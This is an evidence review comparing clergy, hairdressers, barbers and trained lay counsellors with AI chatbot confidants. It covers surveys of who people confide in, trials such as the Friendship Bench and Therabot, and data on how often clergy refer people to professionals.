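# What clergy and other community advisors provide that AI confidants lack

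## Who people turn to first, and what makes an advisor embedded

People in trouble often speak first to someone who is not a therapist. Priests, imams, hairdressers, bartenders and neighbours hear about failing marriages, debt, drinking and depression, usually without clinical training. More recently, people have begun taking the same troubles to AI chatbots, which answer at any hour and cost little or nothing. A good part of what community advisors provide may come from their place in the community rather than from anything said in the conversation, and a chatbot may not be able to provide that part.

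An *embedded advisor* is someone people consult about personal troubles who also has a lasting role in their community, such as a priest, a barber or a trained neighbour. An *AI confidant* is a chatbot, general-purpose or built for companionship, to which a person discloses personal troubles. *Disclosure* means telling another party something private about oneself, and people do it with both. A *first-line counsellor* is the first person outside the household whom someone asks for help with a personal or mental-health problem. Many embedded advisors are first-line counsellors, but a doctor the patient has never met can be one too. A chatbot doesn't count as a first-line counsellor because it is not a person, but someone can consult it before or instead of one.

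### Borderline cases

The definition ties an advisor to a particular community, so the same person can be embedded for some people and not for others. A hospital chaplain with a lasting role on a ward is an embedded advisor for the nurses who have worked beside her for ten years. She is not one for a patient who meets her once, the night before an operation, because he will leave the hospital in three days.

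A helpline volunteer is not an embedded advisor under this definition. The caller does not know the volunteer's name, has no other dealings with the volunteer, and will probably reach someone else next time. Helpline volunteers are still a useful comparison because they are human but not embedded. If they did as well as parish priests on some measure, the priests' standing in their parishes could not be the reason for their success on it.

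A barber whom a man sees every month is an embedded advisor only if the man brings him his troubles. A newly arrived priest counts as embedded from his first day, even though he knows nobody, because parishioners will confide in him as the holder of a post that existed before he came. He still lacks continuity, which means the same relationship lasting over time, along with what the two people have learned in it. He will need some years to acquire that.

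A church can also run its own chatbot. Gloo, a Colorado company that sells technology to churches, offers them an AI assistant called Ministry Chat, trained on each church's own content, according to Gloo's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for a share offering. Such an assistant becomes an AI confidant when a churchgoer asks it whether to leave her husband, but not when she only asks for the time of the Easter service. Because it is software, it is still not an embedded advisor, but the church that runs it has a lasting role in her community, and she knows where to find the people in charge of the church.

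### How often people turn to clergy

The most detailed American evidence on clergy in this role is more than thirty years old. In 1990–92, interviewers for the National Comorbidity Survey questioned a nationally representative sample of 8,098 people aged 15 to 54. They used a structured diagnostic interview to identify those who had had a mental disorder, and asked how old each person was when they first sought treatment. They also asked about treatment in the previous twelve months from six kinds of provider: clergy, general physicians, psychiatrists, other mental health specialists, human services workers and alternative practitioners. Wang, Berglund and Kessler published an analysis in 2003.

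A quarter of the people who had ever sought treatment for a mental disorder had sought it from a member of the clergy, compared with 16.7% each for psychiatrists and general doctors. The clergy's share fell from 31.3% among people who first sought help before 1960 to 23.5% among those who first did so in 1986–91. The earlier figure needs some caution because nobody in the sample was older than 54, so people who reported seeking help before 1960 were recalling, three decades later, something they did in their mid-twenties or earlier.

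People who consulted clergy made an average of 5.7 visits a year, and 56% of them saw no other provider during that year.

Wang and colleagues also looked at how ill these people were, and here their abstract is easy to misread. It puts nearly a quarter of those seeking help from clergy in the group with the most seriously impairing disorders, and adds that the majority of "these people" saw only clergy. A reader may well take that to mean the majority of the seriously ill. The paper's tables do not support that reading. Take 100 people who saw clergy in a given year:

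- 56 saw nobody else, and 14.3% of those 56, or 8 people, were seriously ill.
- Among the full 100, 23.5 were seriously ill (the match with the 1986–91 share above is a coincidence).
- So 8 out of 23.5, about a third of the seriously ill, relied on clergy alone.

The same figures imply that 35% of the 44 people who also had another provider were seriously ill, against 14.3% of the clergy-only group. Sicker people were more likely to have another provider, although the survey does not show whether clergy had referred them. Still, a third of the seriously ill people had only a minister, which is a large share.

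Newer American figures are more limited. Boateng, Sebu and colleagues (2023), in *Religiosity & mental health seeking behaviors among U.S. adults*, followed 2,107 people through three rounds of a national study between 1995 and 2014. Averaged over all participants, including the many who made no visits, yearly visits to religious leaders about an emotional or mental health problem fell from 0.20 to 0.13. Visits to therapists fell from 1.02 to 0.66, so the ratio between them stayed at about one to five. These declines are weak evidence of a national trend, because the participants' average age rose from 46 to 64, older people in the study made fewer visits of both kinds, and 95% of the sample was white. A more reliable finding is that people who identified more strongly with a religion in 1995 went on to make more visits to religious leaders and fewer to therapists.

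Clergy appear to play a smaller part outside the United States. *Roles of Religious and Spiritual Advisors Among Adults in Singapore* reports on a representative survey of 6,616 residents in 2009–10. Among those with a mental illness, 6.6% had ever consulted a religious or spiritual advisor about it, and 2.0% had done so in the past year. The paper also cites a study of six European countries in which 0.6% of all adults had done so in the previous year. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the American figure of a quarter, which counts only people who had sought treatment from someone.

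Religion accounts for much of the gap. Among Singaporeans with a mental illness, 22.6% of Christians had consulted a religious advisor, compared with 1.8% of Buddhists, the country's largest religious group. These figures represent only 23 Christians and 2 Buddhists, but the difference remained after adjustment for age, education, ethnicity and income. The claim that people turn to clergy first therefore applies to some religious traditions in some countries, and is too narrow to support a general theory of confiding.

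### Hairdressers and bartenders

Clergy were one informal option among several, and poorer people seem to have used them less. *Hairdressers as Caregivers* (Cowen, Gesten and colleagues, 1979) starts from a national survey published in 1960. Of the Americans in it who had sought help for an emotional problem, 42% had gone to clergy, 29% to physicians and 18% to mental health professionals. Later work reported that under 15% of low-income people took their problems to clergy or physicians. Cowen, a psychologist at the University of Rochester, wanted to know who the others talked to.

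His team interviewed 90 hairdressers in and around Rochester, New York, for about an hour each. The interviewers counted something as a problem only if the client was moderately to seriously upset and wanted to unburden herself or get advice, which excluded ordinary chat about personal matters. The hairdressers estimated that these problems took up a third of their conversation with clients. They saw 55 customers a week on average and talked with each for 25 minutes, so they spent roughly seven and a half hours a week discussing such problems. Children, physical health and marriage came up most, followed by depression and anxiety.

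The hairdressers were embedded in the sense that they saw the same customers regularly. More than 80% of customers came at least once a month. More than half of the serious problems were discussed over several appointments, and 50 of the 90 hairdressers had received calls for help outside working hours or visits at home. The hairdressers usually responded to problems by sympathizing, keeping the tone light and listening. Trying to get the customer to talk to someone else ranked tenth of the eleven named strategies.

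These findings probably present hairdressers too favorably. Only 53% of those approached gave an interview, nearly three-quarters of the final group owned their shops, and people who dislike hearing about customers' marriages had reason to decline. The researchers did not ask customers for their views. Interviewers rated the hairdressers' effectiveness somewhat lower than the hairdressers did, and neither rating measured whether any client felt better afterwards. In a follow-up under the same title, Cowen, Gesten and Davidson listed the effectiveness of informal helpers among the questions researchers still needed to answer.

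Work on bartenders was more piecemeal. In the late 1960s the psychiatrist Matthew Dumont spent long periods watching a skid-row bar and concluded that it was keeping some homeless men alive. A project in the 1970s trained bartenders to direct troubled patrons to mental health services. In its preliminary interviews, about 80% of bartenders felt some responsibility for such patrons, and 58% could describe something they had done, such as phoning a friend. Cowen and colleagues suspected that the setting affects what people disclose. In a salon, people can talk regularly and at length with someone they have known for a long time. They are more likely to turn to a bartender in a crisis and after a few drinks, and a cab driver hears what people will tell a stranger they expect never to see again. On that account, the cab driver is the closest of the three to an anonymous chatbot.

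A more recent study suggests that informal help remains common, at least in one poor and mostly rural region. Hagler, Hamby and colleagues (2019), in *We almost had the whole block's phone number on the wall*, analysed 170 life-story interviews from southern Appalachia. The interviewers had not asked about help, so the counts include only what people brought up themselves. About 68% mentioned an informal helper, meaning anyone without medical or mental health training, and 9% mentioned a professional. Parents, other relatives and friends were mentioned most often, and religious or community leaders came up in 5% of interviews. One man with two drink-driving convictions dated his turning point to a question from a bar owner. The man drank at the bar seven nights a week, and the owner, who knew this because he was there every night too, asked how in the world he kept it up.

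### Turning to AI

Figures on AI are recent, and most measure trust or openness rather than confiding. Barna, an American research firm that studies Christianity and church life, surveyed 1,514 US adults in November 2025. *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (Barna, 2026) reports that 30% of adults agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as advice from a pastor, as did 34% of practicing Christians and 44% of Millennials. Among practicing Christians, 48% would trust AI at least somewhat with their spiritual growth, compared with 12% of the 442 Protestant pastors in a companion survey. But 83% of practicing Christians worried that AI would misinterpret scripture, and 72% worried that it would replace pastors or other spiritual leaders. On actual use, Barna (2026) reported in an overview of its research that about 40% of practicing Christians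 credit AI with some help in praying, studying the Bible or growing in their faith.

Barna's *How Much Do Americans Trust Christian Churches?* (2026) reports a separate survey from February 2026, in which 2,000 adults rated their trust on a four-point scale that Barna converts to a score from 0 to 100. Family members scored 79, small churches 61, Christian pastors 55, megachurches 36 and AI companies 34. Americans trusted AI companies about as much as megachurches, and they trusted family and small churches more than large or distant institutions.

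Barna produced this research in partnership with Gloo, the company behind Ministry Chat, which lists Barna among its consolidated subsidiaries. Gloo sells AI to churches, so it gains from evidence that churchgoers welcome AI. Barna also published the worries, which do not help its parent company, but the trust figures would carry more weight if a pollster with no stake had repeated them. Gallup provides a partial outside check on the clergy figures. In 2025 it found that 27% of US adults rate the honesty and ethics of clergy as high or very high, a record low, according to Good Faith Media's *Survey Finds Americans' Trust in Clergy Is at an All-Time Low* (2026). Barna's score for pastors, by contrast, had risen two points since 2024. The two surveys asked different questions, and people may think poorly of clergy as a profession while trusting their own.

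In two US studies with 695 participants in total, Zheng, Law and colleagues found in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* that the more religious participants were, the more often they reported asking chatbots for moral advice. This seemed to be mainly because they seek moral advice from more sources of every kind, and to a lesser extent because they granted chatbots more authority. If so, religious people may be consulting chatbots in addition to their pastors rather than instead of them, though a survey taken at a single moment cannot settle this.

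None of this evidence measures how many people take a personal trouble to an AI confidant, or how many take it there first. Zheng and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in early 2026, but that number includes people who only wanted a recipe or a spreadsheet formula. To support a claim that chatbots have overtaken clergy as first confidants, we would need a survey question about chatbots comparable to the one interviewers asked about clergy in 1990–92, and this evidence doesn't include one.

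### The properties to compare

Six properties could explain what embedded advisors offer and AI confidants do not. Referral means directing a person to a particular source of help, with or without assistance in reaching it. Discretion means keeping a disclosure private and judging when somebody else has to know. Continuity means that the same listener remains available and remembers earlier conversations. An advisor with local knowledge knows the person's family, employer and landlord, and may be able to speak to one of them. The capacity to share a burden is the listener's capacity to be affected, and somewhat strained, by what they hear. Accountability is the obligation to explain one's conduct to others who can impose consequences.

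## Whether help from community advisors works

These properties matter little unless people who consult embedded advisors end up better off. The strongest evidence comes from randomized trials, most of which tested *lay health workers*, who are community members without a clinical degree whom a programme trains and supervises to deliver a defined treatment. Ordinary ministers and barbers have had no such training, and researchers have seldom tested their help in comparable trials.

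### The Friendship Bench

The best-known programme of this kind started in Zimbabwe in 2006. Its counsellors are mostly older women, known as grandmothers, who see people on a bench near a health clinic. The grandmother and the client go through the client's problems, choose one that looks manageable and make a specific plan to deal with it, according to *A guide to selecting psychological interventions* (2025). Clients can then join a weekly group for mutual support. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) reports that more than 2,000 community health workers helped deliver the therapy to over 300,000 people in 2023.

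Chibanda, Weiss and colleagues (2016) tested the programme in Harare in *Effect of a Primary Care-Based Psychological Intervention*. They randomized 24 clinics, so everyone at a given clinic received the same kind of care. Half the clinics offered six individual sessions of problem-solving therapy from a lay health worker, with an optional peer group afterwards. The other half gave standard care plus information, education and support on common mental disorders. The 573 participants were adults at the clinics who had screened positive for depression or anxiety on a locally developed questionnaire, scored from 0 to 14.

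Six months later the average score was 3.8 in the Friendship Bench clinics and 8.9 in the others. On a second questionnaire, 13.7% of the Friendship Bench group and 49.9% of the comparison group had symptoms of depression. The researchers reached 91% of participants for this follow-up, so dropout cannot explain much of the gap.

This is a very large effect for six conversations. It is unclear which part of the programme produced it, because the comparison clinics did not offer an equivalent course of sessions with someone who simply listened. Follow-up also ended at six months, and 86% of participants were women.

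A later trial in a rural district found a much smaller benefit. Haas, Kunzekwenyika and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of the Friendship Bench Intervention on Antiretroviral Therapy Outcomes*, randomized 16 health facilities and enrolled 516 adults who were taking HIV medication and had screened positive on the same local questionnaire. Counselling made no significant difference to how regularly patients took their medication, which was the trial's main outcome. Scores on the local questionnaire fell about 1.6 points further in the Friendship Bench group at three, six and nine months, roughly a third of the difference in Harare. By twelve months the gap was 0.8 points and no longer statistically significant. A standard depression questionnaire showed no difference at any visit.

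In the Friendship Bench group, 88% went to all six sessions, so poor attendance was not the reason. The comparison group may have been harder to improve on because nearly all of its members had brief counselling from a nurse trained in mental health, who could also prescribe an antidepressant. Participants also began with an average depression score of 7.7 out of 27, well under the trial's cut-off of 11 for depression, which left limited room for improvement. If either explanation is right, the Harare figures show what the programme adds where people are quite unwell and get little other help.

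Routine clinics may struggle to deliver the sessions. In Malawi, *A Mixed-Methods Process Evaluation* followed 156 patients with mild depression who were starting HIV treatment. 86% began Friendship Bench therapy the same day, but only 13 had six sessions within six months. A counsellor employed by the study gave more than half of the sessions. The clinics' own counsellors were often away in the field, whereas a chatbot would have been available.

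### Healers working alongside health workers

In parts of Ghana and Nigeria, traditional and faith healers look after most people with psychosis, a condition in which hallucinations or delusions cut a person off from reality. Many of these healers house patients on their premises. Treatments include herbs, prayer, divination and fasting, and some healers shackle acutely disturbed patients.

Gureje, Appiah-Poku and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of collaborative care between traditional and faith healers and primary health-care workers*, report the COSIMPO trial, which paired traditional and faith healers with staff from nearby clinics. It covered 51 clusters, each consisting of one clinic and the healers around it, and 307 patients the healers had newly admitted. In the collaborative arm, health workers visited at least once a week. They prescribed antipsychotic drugs, treated infections and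 injuries, and talked with the healer, the patient and the family. The healers continued their own treatments, and the health workers could refer a patient elsewhere only if the healer agreed. In the comparison arm, the healers worked as usual.

| | Healers with health workers | Healers as usual |
|---|---|---|
| Average symptom score at the start (30 best, 210 worst) | 107.3 | 108.9 |
| Average symptom score at six months | 53.4 | 67.6 |
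| Patients exposed to harmful practices at the start | 57% | 42% |
| Patients exposed to harmful practices at six months | 9% | 10% |
| Total cost per patient over six months | $627 | $526 |

After adjustment, patients in the collaborative arm scored 15 points better on symptoms, twice the difference the researchers had set in advance as clinically meaningful. They were also less disabled and more often back at work or keeping house. The assessors at six months did not know which arm a patient belonged to, although the patients could have guessed.

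The claim that collaboration saved money is weaker. Collaboration cost about $100 more per patient over the whole period. Gureje and colleagues call it cost-effective largely because costs in the final three months, including the value of people's time, were lower ($247 against $292). The uncertainty range for that $45 saving runs from a saving of $288 to an added cost of $103.

Harmful practices fell steeply in both arms, with no significant difference between them. The totals combine shackling with scarification and prolonged fasting, so they don't give a rate for shackling alone. Healers in both arms had been trained to avoid these practices, as the ethics committees required, and the researchers monitored both groups closely. The training and monitoring probably helped, but the trial had no group of unmonitored healers, and the average stay was about four months, so part of the fall may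 reflect patients calming down or going home.

A smaller trial shows that better treatment does not by itself get people out of chains. *Joining psychiatric care and faith healing in a prayer camp in Ghana* describes a camp where 71 residents received psychiatric medication along with the usual prayer, fasting and chaining, and 68 received only the usual regime. Over six weeks, the medicated group had significantly fewer symptoms (a moderate effect size of 0.48), but the two groups did not differ significantly in the number of days they spent in chains. The researchers had discouraged chaining, but the camp's staff decided whether to use it.

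Both trials are evidence for adding medical care to a healer's care. In COSIMPO, 64% of patients in the collaborative arm received antipsychotic tablets or other oral medication, and 17% received long-acting injections. Patients whose healers worked as usual also improved, by 41 points, but without an untreated group, nobody can separate the healers' contribution from the tendency of acute episodes to subside. The healers clearly supplied access, since the patients were already living with them and the clinic staff came to the patients.

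### Barbers and congregations

Barbershop programmes are closer to everyday confiding, but the evidence for them is weaker. The strongest trial, reported in *Effectiveness of barber-facilitated "Doing What Matters in Times of Stress" intervention* (Yabunga, Koyiet and colleagues, 2025), took place in two towns in western Kenya. The researchers trained 30 barbers for five days and randomly assigned them to start helping customers immediately or after a five-week wait. The barbers started conversations by playing specially written songs about mental health. Customers aged 18 to 29 with mild or moderate distress then received an illustrated self-help guide or audio exercises, and met the barber three times to discuss them. The trial excluded people at imminent risk of suicide and those with severe mental illness or a substance use disorder.

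After five weeks, 65% of the young people in the immediate group had moved to a milder category of depression, compared with 21% of those waiting. There are reasons to expect the true effect to be smaller:

- Only 9% of the immediate group dropped out, against 27% of the waiting group, and those who left may have differed from those who stayed.
- The barbers knew which group they were in before they recruited anyone, so they could have picked different kinds of customers.
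- People on a waiting list know they are not yet getting help, which can affect how they answer questions about their mood.

In the statistical model, resilience improved more in the immediate group, but the table of individual changes lists 40% of that group as getting worse. The most likely explanation is that the table counts a rise in resilience as a deterioration, because higher scores are worse on every other scale.

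British projects have measured what trained barbers do and feel, but not what happens to their customers. In the London borough of Bexley, the mental health charity Mind trained 24 barbers, 32 hair stylists and 5 tattoo artists to notice distress, ask about suicide and point people to services. *Trusted Spaces for Suicide Prevention* (2026) reports that over seven months they recorded 1,818 conversations related to mental health, or about one a week each. They also recorded 265 instances of signposting, in which they named a service or handed over a leaflet and left the person to make contact. Disclosure usually came gradually, over repeat appointments. The evaluation's summary gives no outcomes for clients. The Scottish Violence Reduction Unit's *Barbers in Arms Project* ran a similar workshop for hairdressing students in Glasgow and found them more confident afterwards, although 52 students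 answered the survey before the workshop and only 30 after it.

Congregations also offer everyday support, and the evidence on whether it helps is correlational. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers surveyed 1,882 Christian and Jewish congregants in South Texas and around Washington, DC. They asked separately about the congregation's leader and its other members, with questions such as whether respondents felt close to them and whether those people would take time to talk over a problem. Members who felt supported by fellow congregants reported less distress, anxiety and anger, and more satisfaction with life. When the researchers controlled for that support, feeling supported by the leader was linked only to greater optimism.

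Support from the leader and support from other members seemed to work together, however. Support from other members was associated with lower distress mainly where the leader was at least averagely supportive. A good minister may shape how a whole congregation treats people in trouble, an effect that a count of counselling sessions would miss. Alternatively, cheerful people may rate everyone around them as supportive. A survey taken at one time cannot show which explanation is right. The two kinds of support together accounted for only a small part of the variation in mental health.

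### From the trials to embeddedness

It is tempting to read the Friendship Bench as proof that a trusted neighbour can do what an outsider or a machine cannot. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Trained local lay workers help people more than usual care does.
2. Their local standing causes some of the benefit.
3. Local standing would still help without the training, the supervision and the treatment manual.
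4. An AI confidant could not produce the same benefit by other means.

The trials in Harare and Kenya support the claim about trained workers, though the rural trial in Zimbabwe suggests that the benefit can be small. None of them separates the effect of local standing from that of the rest of the programme. A grandmother on a bench has standing in the neighbourhood, but she also has a structured therapy, a supervisor and six booked appointments, and the comparison group has none of these. It is also hard to tell how much training such workers usually get. *Methods of training lay individuals in the use of evidence-based services* (Bagchi, Hargwood and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 204 studies and found that a quarter did not name the techniques taught.

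A fairer test would keep the therapy the same and change who delivers it. *A cluster-randomized trial of interventions for adolescent mental disorders in Zimbabwe* (Beji-Chauke, Simms and colleagues, 2025) came close to this. At 26 clinics in Harare, 16- to 19-year-olds were offered Friendship Bench therapy from either community health workers or trained university students. Slightly more accepted when students delivered it, 96% against 87%. After six months, a similar proportion of each group still had significant symptoms. The students were not respected older women of the neighbourhood, so this result counts somewhat against the idea that the therapy works mainly because of a grandmother's standing. However, the odds ratio between the groups was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 1.17), so the trial could have missed a sizeable difference. Participants also said they valued having a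 counsellor their own age, which may have given the students a different kind of standing.

Some clients don't know the grandmother who counsels them. Gogo Dzukwa, a 70-year-old who has worked on a bench in the Harare neighbourhood of Hatcliffe since 2016, told Humphreys (2025), in *Scaling friendship*, that "people may not know me personally", but that they trust her because she comes from the community and will understand much about their lives. If many clients had no history with their counsellor, the results from Harare can't be credited to years of acquaintance or to knowing a particular client's husband and landlord.

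Evidence on advisors who have standing in the community but don't deliver a structured therapy is thinner and less encouraging. Zvandiri, a Zimbabwean programme, trains and mentors 18- to 24-year-olds living with HIV to counsel adolescents who also have the virus. *Peer-led counselling with problem discussion therapy for adolescents living with HIV* describes an earlier trial in which the programme controlled the virus better than standard care did but was no better at treating common mental disorders. In interviews, the adolescents nevertheless said that parts of it had been good for their mental health. Shared experience and a place in the same community evidently helped in some way, but not enough to improve the measured rates of depression and anxiety more than standard care did. This is a reason for caution about testimonials from satisfied parishioners and chatbot users alike.

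Hardly any studies have tested whether untrained clergy help the people who consult them. Figures on how many Americans visit them measure demand rather than benefit. Evidence on traditional healers is also scarce. As of 2016, *Psychosis and help-seeking behavior in rural KwaZulu Natal* found only one diagnostically rigorous study of how people with psychosis fared under traditional healers in sub-Saharan Africa. *Church-based problem-solving therapy for adolescent girls and young women* (2026) sets out the protocol for a planned trial in churches in Lusaka, Zambia, which adapts the Friendship Bench for survivors of gender-based violence. Its counsellors will deliver a defined therapy, so the trial will not test what a pastor ordinarily does.

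This lack of trials is not evidence that ordinary pastoral help fails. It would be difficult to randomly assign people to have a minister, and symptom scores don't measure much of what ministers do, such as visiting the dying. But the Friendship Bench offers a different kind of help, so its results don't show that untrained advisors are effective.

### Trials of AI support

Trials of chatbots leave similar gaps. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College built specifically for therapy. They enrolled 210 American adults with significant symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, and excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. Half used Therabot for four weeks and the rest went on a waiting list.

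Among participants with depression, scores fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points on the waiting list after four weeks. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot. Participants used it for more than six hours on average and rated their working relationship with it about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist.

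These effects are substantial, and they make it hard to argue that people need a human listener to feel better. But comparing Therabot with a waiting list makes it look better than it is, as it does with the Kenyan barbers. The trial's staff also read the conversations and contacted participants when someone seemed to be at risk or the chatbot had given inappropriate advice. People who confide in a general-purpose chatbot at home have no such supervision, so the result applies only partly to them, just as the Friendship Bench results apply only partly to an untrained neighbour.

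Fewer studies compare a chatbot with a human being. Spytska (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, randomized 104 women with anxiety disorders in Ukrainian war zones to either daily support from a chatbot called Friend or hour-long sessions with a psychotherapist three times a week. Anxiety on a standard clinical scale fell by 30% with the chatbot and 45% with the therapist. The therapist did better, but was a trained professional giving three hours a week, far more than most people get from a therapist or a priest.

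In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or by voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. People who used it more each day were lonelier and socialized less at the end. The researchers did not randomize the amount of use, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. Because every group used a chatbot, the trial cannot show whether using one is better or worse than going without.

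None of these trials compares an AI with an embedded advisor. The Kenyan barbers and Therabot seem the closest match, since both helped people at lower risk over about a month and were compared with waiting lists. But the participants lived in very different circumstances, and one analysis counts moves between severity categories while the other gives average changes in score. A direct test would offer the same six sessions of problem-solving therapy to three randomized groups: one with a lay worker from the neighbourhood, one with an equally trained worker from elsewhere, and one with a chatbot. Comparing the two human groups would estimate what local standing adds, and comparing the outsider with the chatbot would estimate what a human adds without that standing.

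## Referral to professional help

Some people who confide in a priest or a chatbot need treatment that neither can give. An advisor may help them most by getting them to someone who can provide it. Some ways of doing this require much more of the advisor than others.

Suppose a man tells his pastor that he has hardly slept or eaten for a month. *Signposting* means naming a service and leaving him to contact it, which requires little more than an up-to-date list. For a *referral*, the pastor has to judge what kind of trouble the man is in and know which clinic treats it, whether it has room and whether the man can pay. A *handoff* is a referral in which the pastor makes or joins the first contact, for example by phoning the clinic while the man sits in the office. It requires the man's consent, some time and a clinic that will deal with a pastor. *Follow-up* means asking the man later whether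 he went and how it was, which is possible only if they speak again and the pastor remembers to ask.

Clergy referrals can break down. One minister interviewed for *Utilizing a church-based platform for mental health interventions* described counselling a woman who seemed to be drawing closer to the church, but "there wasn't a follow-up option and she disappeared again". Pattison's older account, *Problems and Possibilities of Interprofessional Cooperation*, describes community mental health centres that accepted referrals only from doctors and social agencies, so ministers could not refer people to them directly.

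A chatbot can tell users about professional services at any hour. If it asks where they live and what they can afford, it can also find a suitable clinic and refer them to it. It can hand them over directly only if the service has set up a way for it to do so. A chatbot that waits for the user to write first cannot follow up with someone who never comes back.

### What clergy intend and what they do

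Most American clergy say they would encourage a depressed person to see a professional. Holleman and Chaves (2023), in *US Religious Leaders' Views on the Etiology and Treatment of Depression*, analysed answers from 890 congregation leaders in a nationally representative survey conducted from February 2019 to June 2020. They found that 90% would encourage someone with depressive symptoms to see a mental health professional, and 87% would encourage them to take prescribed medication. While 84% would also encourage religious activity, only 10% would do so without recommending a professional as well. According to Duke University's *Most Clergy Follow Science on Depression Treatment, Duke Study Finds*, leaders of Black Protestant and white evangelical congregations were the most likely to recommend only religious activity, but only about 15% of them did.

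*Collaboration Between Psychiatrists and Clergy in Recognizing and Treating Serious Mental Illness* (Farrell and Goebert, 2008) cites studies from 1962 to 1986 in which clergy reported referring fewer than 10% of the people they counselled to mental health specialists.

The nine-in-ten figure is a percentage of clergy, while the figure of fewer than one in ten is a percentage of the people they counselled, so together they don't show that most clergy who promise to refer fail to do so. If 100 pastors each counsel 20 people in a year, and 90 of the pastors send one person each to a psychologist, then 90% of the pastors have made a referral, but only 4.5% of the people have received one.

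The two figures also cover different problems. Holleman and Chaves asked about depression, whereas the older studies covered everyone who came for counselling, including people with a bereavement or a difficult marriage who may not have needed a specialist. Encouraging someone to see a professional is also easier than referring them to one. The survey came more than thirty years after the newest of the older studies. Harold Koenig, a Duke psychiatrist who did not work on the survey, told the university that clergy and mental health professionals had moved somewhat closer in their views of mental illness over the last couple of decades.

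Newer data on what clergy do also mostly count clergy rather than the people they advise. *An Examination of the Impact of Clergy-Involved Mental Health Activities* (Boateng, Britt and colleagues, 2024) used the same 2019–20 survey, restricted to 636 leaders with complete answers. In the previous twelve months, 78% had encouraged at least one person to see a mental health professional, and 76% had received at least one request for help with mental illness. Some of the gap between the 90% who would encourage treatment and the 78% who had done so may therefore come from leaders who met nobody in need of it. But one recommendation in the year was enough to be counted in the 78%, so a pastor who recommended a psychologist to one of sixteen troubled people and counseled the rest without a referral counts the same as a pastor who recommended one to all sixteen.

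VanderWaal, Hernandez and Sandman (2012), in *The Gatekeepers*, came closer to measuring a referral rate. They surveyed 179 Christian clergy in one Michigan county in 2009–10, and 83% said they would be likely to refer a church member with depression. Over the previous six months, 30% had referred nobody to a mental health counsellor, 47% had referred one to five people and 23% had referred six or more. (The article's text gives 7% for the last group, but its table adds up to 23%.) These bands imply an average of roughly two and a half to five referrals per minister. More than half of the ministers encountered mental health problems at least monthly. However, the researchers did not ask how many people with serious problems each minister had seen. They acknowledge that the ministers may therefore have referred a few of these people or all of them.

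*Clergy as a frontline mental health service*, by Heseltine-Carp and Hoskins, surveyed 124 clergy in Wales and concluded that 60–80% regularly referred people with mental health problems to a healthcare professional. Only 14% of the clergy contacted replied, and those interested in mental health were probably more likely to reply.

Together, the newer surveys suggest that the old figure of under 10% is a poor guide to what clergy do now, but they do not provide a new one. That would require following the people who confide in clergy. The American survey of 1990–92 came closest. It found that more than half of the people who saw clergy saw no other provider that year, but it could not show how many of them had ignored a minister's advice to see a doctor.

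### Why clergy hold on to people

One reason is that ordinary depression does not always look like an illness. Heseltine-Carp and Hoskins gave the Welsh clergy seven written cases that all met the diagnostic criteria for a disorder. The clergy were very good at recognizing and referring people with schizophrenia or suicidal thoughts. For depression, generalized anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder with religious themes, about half were unlikely to recognize a mental health condition and refer the person, or were unsure whether they would. Some attributed these cases to loneliness or overwork. They wanted to look for the root cause or draw the person into the church family first, and involve a doctor only if the problem persisted.

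This plan makes some sense, since company may well make a lonely person feel better. The danger is that nobody decides when it has failed. Clergy elsewhere have trouble recognizing different conditions. In a Peruvian city, more than 85% of religious leaders correctly identified depression but fewer than two-thirds identified schizophrenia, according to *Religious leaders' perceptions of the identification and referral*.

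Many clergy also consider themselves suited to treat depression. In *The Influence of Secular and Theological Education on Pastors' Depression Intervention Decisions*, Payne (2013) surveyed 204 Protestant pastors in California. Of these, 80% agreed that the pastor is the best person to talk to about depression, and 77% agreed that the best treatment is referral to a mental health center. Payne counted "occasionally true" as agreement, so pastors could agree with both statements without contradiction, and at least 57% did. Most of these pastors apparently believed that they should help some depressed people themselves and refer others elsewhere.

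Pastors who doubt their own skills may be quicker to refer people to professionals. In *Referral by Clergy Who Counsel Older Adults*, a study of 493 clergy, those who felt less prepared to counsel were more likely to say they would refer. But *A Pilot Survey of Clergy Regarding Mental Health Care for Children* (Blalock and Dew, 2012) describes a survey by Farrell and Goebert of Protestant ministers in Hawaii, most of whom felt undertrained to recognize mental illness. Of those who felt inadequately trained, 40% said they would still counsel the people in the researchers' written cases themselves.

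Other obstacles lie outside the church. Blalock and Dew's own survey, which had only 25 respondents, mostly white Protestants in North Carolina, gives some idea of the practical problems clergy face when a child needs help. Of the respondents, 84% named lack of insurance as a large barrier, 68% named uncertainty about where to refer, and 64% said that professionals did not understand their members' spiritual needs. In Michigan, over 85% of ministers considered it important that a counsellor be a Christian, which limits their choice of referrals. Pattison adds that clergy of low social standing feared that dealing with high-status professionals would make them look inferior.

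Referrals also tend to go one way, from clergy to health professionals. On average across the conditions listed, 80% of the Welsh clergy had never received a referral from a health professional. A minister who sends someone to a clinic may reasonably expect to hear nothing more about them.

There is less evidence that clergy fail to refer people because they worry about confidentiality or believe that mental illness has spiritual causes. Only about 4% of the Michigan ministers said that fear of a breach of confidentiality had stopped them from referring. For *Sometimes sheep need a vet*, Muthaih, Caplin and colleagues (2026) interviewed 29 Pentecostal ministers in Canada, who typically saw a spiritual component in mental illness. The ministers offered spiritual care themselves but also often urged people to see professionals.

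Finally, people counselled by clergy may not want to switch to a professional. Hooley, Wang and Hodge's *Clergy-Provided Mental Health Services* analysed answers from 204 Americans who had gone to clergy for mental health care. Of these, 92% were satisfied with the care and 94% found it helpful. Satisfaction is weak evidence that anyone's depression improved, but satisfied people have little reason to start again with a professional they don't know and would have to pay.

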